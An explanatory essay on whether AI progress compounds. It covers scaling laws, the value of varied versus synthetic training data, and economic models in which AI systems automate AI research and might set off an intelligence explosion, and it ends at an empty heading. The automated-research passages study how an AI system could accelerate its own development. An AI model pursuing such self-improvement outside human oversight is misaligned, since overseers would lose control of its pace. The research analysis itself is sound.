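# Does AI progress compound, and what would the loss of novel and varied training data do to it?

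## What does it mean for AI progress to compound, and what makes training data varied?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have gained abilities quickly in recent years, and forecasts often depend on whether those gains lead to further ones. Progress compounds when earlier gains in capability make later gains larger or easier to obtain, as might happen if AI systems did part of the research that produces their successors. Progress plateaus when yearly gains shrink toward zero despite continued effort. Whether progress compounds or plateaus depends partly on training data. Current systems learn from very large collections of text, most of it written by people, and developers may run short of fresh human text or find it mixed with machine-generated text. How much such a loss would matter depends on how the systems learn and on what "compounding" and "variety" mean.

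### How developers make a language model

Most of the systems in question are large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a word or part of a word ("unlikely" might become "un" and "likely"). A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next.

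Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two stages of training in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the model text, compare its predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. They repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which for a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The training error, which researchers usually call "loss", measures how far off the predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens. The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1, and about 1.95 if it gave it a probability of one in seven. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations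 in the whole process.

Pretraining yields a base model, which has learned a great deal but mostly just continues the text it is given. Post-training makes it more useful by training it further on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Developers also collect people's ratings of its outputs and reward the kind of output that people prefer. For mathematics and programming, they can use a verifiable reward, which comes from automatically checking whether a program passes its tests or a proof is correct. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. The best-known formula in the field, however, describes only pretraining.

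### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and proposed this form:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the error, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the experiments. *E* is the error that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can deduce the word after "My sister's name is", however much they have read. The middle term is the error added by the model's limited size, and it falls as the model grows. The last term is the error added by limited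 training text, and it falls as the data grow.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their estimates are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658. For Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), these constants give a predicted error of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Doubling the text without changing the model lowers the error by 0.017, and doubling it again lowers it by another 0.013. Halving the data term (0.075) takes about 6.7 times as much text.

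Enlarging only the model is also inefficient. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Since training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, a developer who quadruples compute should double both. The ratio used for their Chinchilla model, 20 tokens per parameter, became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often deliberately go far beyond this ratio, because a small model trained on a lot of text takes little compute to run afterwards. Either way, progress by scaling has required more and more text.

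The floor depends on which formula is used, so it is not a known ceiling on AI. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to the same 117 training runs on program code. The form above gives a floor of about 0.22. A more elaborate formula gives a floor of zero and fits slightly better (an average error of 0.82 percent against 1.03). *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows that model size and data interact, so enlarging both together lowers the error by more than the simple sum allows. It also shows that the simple sum is off by several percent where the two are most out of balance. A data shortage would produce one of those cases, a big model with too little text.

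A more basic limitation is that *D* only counts tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on fewer tokens than their dataset contained, so their formula describes the effect of adding unseen text of much the same kind. It has no term for repeated text or for how varied the text is.

### What "progress compounds" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different claims, and a savings account helps to pull them apart.

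One claim is that capability grows exponentially by some measure. Suppose a balance of £1,000 grows by 5 percent every year. The bank may be paying 5 percent interest, or it may be paying nothing while the owner deposits £50 in the first year, £52.50 in the second, and so on. Someone who sees only the yearly balance cannot tell which is happening.

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate, made before the end of 2025, that the complexity of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. But the resources going into AI have also grown quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, and that the total quantity of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Since this growth could also produce an exponential curve, the curve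 alone is weak evidence that gains in AI lead to further gains. The choice of measure matters too, since the same models can look exponential by the length of the tasks they finish while their training error falls by smaller and smaller amounts.

A different claim is that later gains build on earlier ones but become harder to get. A savings account would work this way if its interest rate fell as the balance rose, say from 5 percent at £1,000 to 2.5 percent at £4,000. The earlier savings would still help, since yearly interest would double from £50 to £100, but the percentage growth would halve. Keeping the balance growing at 5 percent would take larger and larger deposits. Much of technology seems to follow this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required ever more research effort.

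The strongest claim is self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a growth rate that rises with the level of the technology while outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing hardware, stay fixed. In the savings account, this would mean that the owner deposits nothing and the bank raises the interest rate as the balance grows, for example from 5 percent at £1,000 to 10 percent at £4,000. Ordinary compound interest is the borderline case, because it adds more pounds each year at a constant rate. Whether AI progress accelerates in this way depends on how strongly capability feeds back into research compared with how fast further improvements become harder to find. Handing all the research over to AI would not be enough by itself, since the automated researchers could run into the same rising difficulty.

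In a plateau, the owner still pays in £50 every year, but fees take a growing part of it, so the balance rises by £50, then £25, then £12.50, and never passes £1,100. A growth rate can fall without a plateau, as it did in the account whose rate dropped to 2.5 percent while it added more pounds per year than before. The account at the bank that pays no interest hasn't plateaued either if it stops growing because its owner stops depositing. Likewise, if AI progress stalled because investment dried up, that would show how much progress had depended on investment, but little about what continued effort could have achieved. Acceleration can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level computing routine that already runs at 50 percent efficiency, which research can improve by at most a factor of two.

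### New, varied and unusual text

Talk of "fresh" or "good" data often conflates several properties. A text is new to a model if the model has not trained on it. A collection is varied, or diverse, if it covers many distinct facts, tasks, styles and situations. A text is unusual if little else in the data resembles it. Researchers collectively call such rare facts, styles and cases the tail.

Each property can occur without the other two. Tomorrow's weather bulletin for a single town is new, but "light rain, 14 degrees, wind from the west" follows a common pattern, and a full year of such bulletins still covers one subject. A popular children's encyclopedia that the model has already trained on is varied, with entries on subjects as different as volcanoes, fractions and the French Revolution, but none of it is new and thousands of other pages give the same facts. A manual on tuning one church's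 bells that the model has already trained on is unusual, but it is neither new nor varied.

The distinction has practical consequences, because a developer can gain one property while losing another. More text need not mean more variety, for a start. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), a case study of a French language model, compares training sets by entropy, a statistic that rises when a collection spreads more evenly over more categories. The full set of 2.4 billion words scores 7.55. A random selection of 401 million words scores 7.59, practically the same. A selection of 397 million words chosen for diversity scores 8.53, with a sixth of the text. (Whether a model learns more from the smaller set is a separate matter, which entropy cannot settle.)

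Quality is also distinct from diversity. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) treats quality as the correctness of individual texts and diversity as coverage across a whole set. It notes that accurate encyclopedia prose can be high in quality and low in diversity, while broad web text full of factual errors is the reverse. Filtering for quality can reduce diversity. A common way to clean web text is to score each page by how well a reference model predicts it and discard the pages with the worst scores. This removes garbled text, but it can also remove good text of a kind the model has rarely seen. Wu warns that aggressive filtering can discard rare language patterns and specialist knowledge along with the noise.

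Such a loss is easy to miss because training error is an average. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's expected error over all real data from its expected error on rare cases, and points out that the second can get worse while the first holds steady. Suppose, for illustration, that rare cases make up 1 percent of the tokens and the error on them rises from 4 to 5. The overall average rises by 0.01, which is less than the improvement Chinchilla would have gained from doubling its training text. A developer who tracked only the average could therefore see progress while the model got worse on rare cases.

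### Synthetic data and the link to compounding

Synthetic data is training data that a model produced, rather than data recorded from people or the world. Some writers also count the output of simulations and other programs. A model may write texts from an instruction alone, or it may paraphrase or translate existing human texts. Wu prefers to call the latter augmentation, since the result is still based on a real collection. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

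A model can write ten thousand weather bulletins in an afternoon that are new, in the sense that nobody has trained on them, but add no variety. Because a model samples from its own estimate of what text looks like, it seldom produces anything to which it assigns a low probability. This is the intuition behind worries about model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It is only an intuition, and it leaves out what developers do with the output, such as checking it, selecting from it or mixing it with human text.

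Synthetic data also lets one generation of models directly shape the next. If capability feeds back into research, a model that learned less from poorer data would also contribute less to developing its successor. The damage need not be permanent in either case, because a developer who has kept the older human text can train the next model on it again. Researchers also disagree about how tightly data constrains progress. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of high-quality data among the possible bottlenecks, but they also cite the argument that most improvements in training methods get more out of each unit of data, in which case a shortage might never limit progress.

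The effect of a loss on the savings account depends on the kind of loss. If the saver withdraws £100 from an opening deposit of £1,000 that earns a steady 5 percent a year, the account will always be a little over two years behind where it would have been. If the interest rate falls instead, the delay grows every year. Both losses can happen in an account that compounds, and so can a loss that the next deposit replaces. Anyone who claims that a decline in varied data would be carried forward therefore has to show how it passes from one generation of models to the next, and how much of it remains.

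## When do gains in AI capability speed up further gains?

The economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation closely resembles the savings account whose interest rate depends on its balance. In the model, the flow of new improvements depends on how much research people do and how advanced the technology already is. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If developers can match last year's model with a third of the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

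### Three kinds of growth

Earlier discoveries help later research by supplying tools and hinder it by leaving fewer easy discoveries to make. Economists express the net effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency and *E* for the elasticity of the rate of new improvements with respect to *A*. If *E* is 0.5, raising *A* by 1 percent raises the rate of new improvements by about 0.5 percent, with research effort unchanged.

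If effort and *E* both stay constant, a convenient choice of units gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{E}$$

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises. Starting from *A* = 1, different values of *E* soon lead to very different results:

| *E* | *A* at *t* = 1 | *A* at *t* = 1.5 | Growth rate at *t* = 0 | Growth rate at *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 100% | 67% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 100% | 100% |
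| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 100% | 200% |

When *E* is below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology improves. Progress can still compound, since with *E* at 0.5 each period adds more than the one before. The gains shrink only if *E* is negative, and even then *A* grows without limit. With *E* at −1, for example, *A* reaches 3 at *t* = 4 and 5 at *t* = 12. Growth is exponential when *E* is 1, and the growth rate itself keeps rising when *E* is above 1.

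With *E* at 1.5, *A* becomes infinite at *t* = 2, which no real technology will do. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats such infinities as a sign that the formula must stop fitting before then, though it might first fit well over a very large range of capability.

### When AI does the research

In its usual form, Jones's model makes the flow of improvements proportional to $L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$, where *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent *λ* is normally at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* is larger the faster ideas get harder to find. With a fixed human staff, *E* equals 1 − *β*, so *E* is below 1 whenever *β* is positive. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of past software and AI research that also estimate *E* to be below 1 if there is no other feedback.

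Now suppose AI systems can do the whole job. If they run twice as efficiently, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Ord substitutes this into Jones's formula and gets an exponent of 1 + *λ* − *β*, which exceeds 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. For example, if *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.5, automation raises *E* from 0.5 to 1.3, and the growth rate rises. If *β* is 0.9, automation raises *E* from 0.1 to 0.9. Progress is then much faster than with human researchers, but the growth rate still falls.

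At present AI does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into links that someone could measure separately. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{return to research}\\ \times\ &\text{response of research effort to capability}\\ \times\ &\text{response of capability to efficiency} \;>\; 1\end{aligned}$$

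Each factor is an elasticity. The return to research, *λ*/*β* in Jones's notation, is the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually follows from 1 percent more research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Multiplying the factors gives the further percentage gain in efficiency that a 1 percent gain produces through better models and the research they do. If that further gain is more than 1 percent, the growth rate rises.

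### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues put values on two of the factors. They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is valid if growth has been steady. One estimate is that efficiency triples every year. Staff and chips have also roughly tripled every year, so the estimated return is about 1.

To link efficiency to capability, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Past models with twice the training compute have scored about 4.5 points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency raises the score by the same amount. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency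 is about 6.5.

They have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how strong the response would need to be. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. At that rate, the 4.5 points from a doubling of efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

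The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent (a program that does multi-step programming work by itself). Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which makes the product of the three factors about 0.56.

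Even 9 percent is probably too high as an average. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own guess, and it applies to the work people do, while research effort also includes the compute used for experiments. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be 2 to 4 percent per point.

But an average can hide a rising trend. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 8 of the 16 points raised productivity by a factor of 1.2 and the last 8 produced the rest of the fourfold gain. Each early point would then have raised productivity by about 2 percent, and each recent one by about 16 percent, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be growing, since the step from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

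The threshold is also uncertain. The paper cites another estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year when improvements from the entire training process are included. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, so a 9 percent response would exceed it. Research effort has probably been growing faster than that lately, which would push the threshold back up. The calculation is therefore better evidence about which quantities matter than about whether AI is above the threshold.

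### The case for acceleration after full automation

Most arguments for acceleration concern a later stage, when AI can do all or nearly all of the research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster. If so, and if the number of AI researchers grew in proportion to software improvements, each doubling of the workforce would lead to more than one further doubling. A sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models the size of the speed-up but relies heavily on the same earlier estimates, so it adds little independent support.

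The more recent *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes a return below 1.

Chan and colleagues estimate how fast progress might become by averaging the three subfields, which gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. After full automation, each doubling of software quality would multiply the growth rate by about 1.31, so the next doubling would take 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation ignores limits on compute and data.

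A *λ* of 1.40 is odd because it implies that twice as many researchers would make more than twice as much progress. But setting *λ* to 1 and keeping the ratio of *λ* to *β* the same only changes the result from 17 months to about 23. A ratio below 1, which two of the intervals allow, would remove the acceleration.

Chan and colleagues also explain why the ratio could be too high or too low. The historical data come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some progress credited to researchers may have depended on more compute. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. Nearly all measure how efficiently models can be trained, although the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can be run.

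Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that standard models treat AI research as a headcount and so imply, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher. His model separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of compute, on tasks it can do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). If only efficiency improves, progress eventually depends on how fast people finish the remaining tasks, while if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

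The human share of the work need not reach zero, though. Tadepalli derives a formula for the most research that a fixed human staff could support if automated labour were unlimited. Using his preferred value for how easily one research task can substitute for another, when AI can do half the tasks, the maximum is about 6 times what the staff could do alone. When AI can do 90 percent, it is about 370 times. The maximum rises steeply as the human share shrinks because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a compatible result from a 2026 paper by Davidson and others, which finds that progress can explode even if some tasks remain unautomated, provided that automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

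Tadepalli uses historical trends to estimate returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Acceleration requires both to exceed 1. The 95 percent intervals are again wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Acceleration occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. This result is compatible with the 9 percent estimate, because that estimate describes how much AI has helped so far, while Tadepalli's model describes where past trends would eventually lead. His model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which many sceptics consider the main obstacle.

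### Compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a million automated researchers share the chips that served a thousand people, most may be waiting to run experiments. Whether this would stop acceleration depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments, for instance through better experimental design.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. If it is above 1, a firm can make up for scarce compute with more labour. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. In that case, progress could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as the technology advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

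The estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and a larger shift towards compute in response implies that the two are easier to substitute. The simpler version of the calculation gives 2.58, which means that labour readily replaces compute. A second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so it counts how many experiments close to full size a firm could afford. It gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

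The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every firm. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a firm can run, even in the version where that number matters most. Cunningham and colleagues cite a quite different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90 percent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

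Forethought argues that better algorithms ease the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. This helps if small experiments are enough, but not if experiments must be close to full size. Whitfill and Wu note that an algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed for the training run it has to resemble. A developer would then build a model twice as large in effective terms, and could run no more near-full-size experiments than before. Predicting large-scale results from small experiments is a more promising way around the bottleneck. Researchers already do this with scaling laws, and AI might learn to do it better than people.

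Compute can also grow, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can add to acceleration or even produce it alone. It is slower than a loop that runs through software because it requires building factories and data centres. For now, investors provide most of the money, so the loop depends partly on their expectations.

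### Improvements that work only at large scale

Fixed compute could limit further gains even if experiments required no compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions had produced the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023. An earlier study had estimated those gains at a factor of 22,000. They ran ablation experiments, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error.

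At small scale, the changes could account for less than a factor of ten. Most were worth less than a factor of two each, and their gains overlapped. All the changes together yielded a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

Much of the missing progress seems to appear only with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as they required a lower error, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolated to a large 2023 training run, the change of design is worth a factor of 352. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a better division of compute between model size and text, which is worth a factor of 3.7. All the other changes together are worth 2.6, and the three factors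 multiply to roughly 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that total comes from the first two changes, whose value depends on scale.

The extrapolation is long, since the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters and Chinchilla had over 2,000 times as many. Even so, the two changes still account for most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues raise or lower the gap between the designs' scaling exponents by 25 percent. The study doesn't cover the newer training methods that use verifiable rewards, and it covers improvements in data only through other people's estimates. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the study may even understate the pattern. Gundlach and colleagues give a constant twofold gain to "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token, but other studies find larger gains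 that grow with scale.

This bears directly on the return to research. If efficiency tripled each year partly because compute was growing, research would achieve less with compute held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where *C* is capability and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 or 200 adds nothing. For a less extreme case, one can take the estimate, also from Gundlach and colleagues, that efficiency at small scale grew only 1.5-fold a year. If effort tripled each year, the return to research falls from 1 to 0.37, and the required response of research effort to capability becomes 2.7 times as strong.

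Past progress may be a biased guide to future algorithmic gains. Cunningham and colleagues point out that while their budgets kept growing, developers had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. Researchers, human or automated, would search differently if they expected no more chips. Forethought adds that each new level of compute may open up its own set of possible improvements, and that a future set could be much richer than those found so far. Either argument could be true, but both are conjectures about undiscovered algorithms, while at least some experimental evidence suggests that algorithmic gains depend on scale.

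### Easy improvements first

AI may also be good at finding easy improvements and soon run out of them. In Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model, an AI system can pick apples only up to a certain height, so running more copies of it picks the low apples faster but doesn't reach the higher ones.

Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment consistent with this pattern, using NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. AI agents at first found ways to speed up training at low cost, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns diminished much more slowly for human contributors, whose labour METR valued at about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so its exact shape is unreliable.

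The experiment tests the value of more work by the *same* model. The feedback loop also depends on the value of a *better* model, which might find improvements that the current one can't. If these results hold generally, spending more on today's agents will not set off an acceleration, and any acceleration will depend on how much more each new generation can find. Tadepalli's model treats this as the return to capability, which he estimates to be the higher of his two returns, but with the wider interval.

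### Time to train

A better AI system can't help with research until it has been trained, and Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Equations like the ones above leave out this delay because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord instead counts separate rounds of the loop and asks how long each takes. If every round takes three months, there are four a year, so any finite period contains a finite number of finite gains, which cannot add up to infinity. The total could become infinite only if the rounds quickly shortened towards zero.

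Capability can grow faster than exponentially even if each cycle of improvement takes a fixed time. For example, three successive three-month cycles might raise capability by 10, 20 and then 40 percent. The length of each cycle still limits how sharply progress can accelerate. Developers can shorten the cycle with better algorithms, which reduce the training needed for a given capability. They can also keep improving an existing model through post-training.

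### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

In the argument so far, efficiency and capability are single numbers, but AI helps with some kinds of research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts of research that AI helps less with become the bottleneck.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that process cuts the total from 100 to 75, which raises overall efficiency by a third. The next doubling cuts the total to 62.5, a gain of 20 percent, and the one after that gives 11 percent. The total never falls below 50, however efficient the improved process becomes. Someone who measured only the first doubling might take it for the start of a lasting acceleration.

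Spurts are most likely where results are quick and inexpensive to check. An agent trying to make a program run faster can time the result immediately, whereas testing a new network design may take an expensive training run. This calls for caution about early successes, because Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of their measured gains (again on a logarithmic scale) to a change in network design.

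The same unevenness can affect what the resulting models are good at. The loop requires only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. AI could get better at these faster and faster while the broad capabilities that matter for most work in the economy lag behind. Progress might then be very fast in programming and parts of mathematics, where software can check results automatically, and slow in fields where results are harder to check.

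In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the condition for broad capabilities to accelerate has one more term, which measures how their response to efficiency changes as efficiency rises. If *E* is 1.2, algorithmic efficiency accelerates. But if each 1 percent gain in efficiency also makes broad capabilities 0.3 percent less responsive to further gains, the sum is 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth rate falls. A shortage of suitable training data for those broader skills is one reason the response might weaken.

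A narrow acceleration could also spread to other capabilities. An AI system that only optimizes algorithms might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use, and either would help with tasks that nobody can check automatically. Cunningham and colleagues think this is possible, but that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term.

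## How much of past AI progress came from better training data?

The estimates of the return to research attributed growth in algorithmic efficiency to better algorithms, but part of it came from better training data. Researchers usually measure this growth as whatever improvement compute does not explain. Suppose a better network design halves the compute needed to match an old model, and better training text then cuts the remainder to a fifth. Comparing the old and new models shows a tenfold gain in efficiency, but not how much of it came from the design and how much from the text.

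The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. More detailed breakdowns can also fail to isolate the effect of better data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides gains in test scores among scaling, progress shared by all firms, advantages of particular firms and effects of individual models, and better data could fall under any of the last three.

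### The argument that data did most of the work

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most so-called algorithmic progress is progress in data. He thinks few recent algorithms made a large difference. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has almost the same network design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2, but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training dataset, which is larger and much closer to the benchmark tasks. He also points out that the training-data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, which as far as he could tell came mostly from AI developers.

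Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers. If he is right, some of what counts as better data improves models on tested skills but leaves them with less rare knowledge. But he argues from experience in the field and offers no measurements.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, considers Millidge's argument the best one for the data explanation. In an essay for Epoch AI, he adds that algorithms alone seem insufficient to explain the measured gains. His best guess is that efficiency rises about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At that tenfold rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, but their designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain.

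Distillation might account for part of the gap. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress. Ho therefore thinks efficiency gains that grow with scale must also have contributed, though he is not sure either explanation fits the numbers. For the most recent year, he leans towards data as the explanation, because capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

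### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

Millidge proposed a direct test, training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data. A recipe covers the network design, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published such an experiment in September 2026. They chose one public recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The first data set is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, for which a small program called a classifier picked pages from a far larger crawl by predicting which would improve a model's results.

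Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations once with $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ operations. To see how the gains changed with scale, they also trained models at five compute budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ operations, repeating each run with at least three random starting points. At each budget, they looked for the best split of compute between model size and amount of training text. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, these budgets imply models of roughly 30 to 290 million parameters. The largest budget was about a 60,000th of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

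All runs split text into tokens the same way. Patel and Han could not rank the models by training error, because some data sets are easier to predict than others. Instead, they ranked them by their scores on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At the largest budget, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold compared with the oldest (1.51-fold a year), and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year). Upgrading both together reduced it about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year), less than the 44-fold expected if the two savings multiplied.

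Patel and Han call the gains from data and recipes mostly independent, because the sum of a fixed effect for each explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But the gains overlap a good deal when measured in compute. If both separate figures start from the 2019 combination, a new recipe is worth 3.7 times as much compute with old data but only about 1.25 times as much with new data. New data are worth 12 times as much compute with the old recipe and about 4 times as much with the new one. Data contribute more in either order, but their exact share depends on which upgrade one counts first.

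A rougher calculation supports the same conclusion. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's test scores for about $73 of computing, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent. He guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware and 8 from better data. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600 and did not check them in detail.

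Patel and Han doubt that pretraining improved mostly because of better data, even though their numbers seem to support that view. They think the main achievement of model research was making large amounts of compute usable at all. Large training runs tend to break down or run out of chip memory, and many inventions fixed these problems without saving any compute in a small run. They also expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good. Other tests, such as coding problems, might have given very different figures. The experiment doesn't cover post-training or the text that developers commission from experts or generate with models. Such text is much of what Millidge had in mind.

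### Prediction error and test scores

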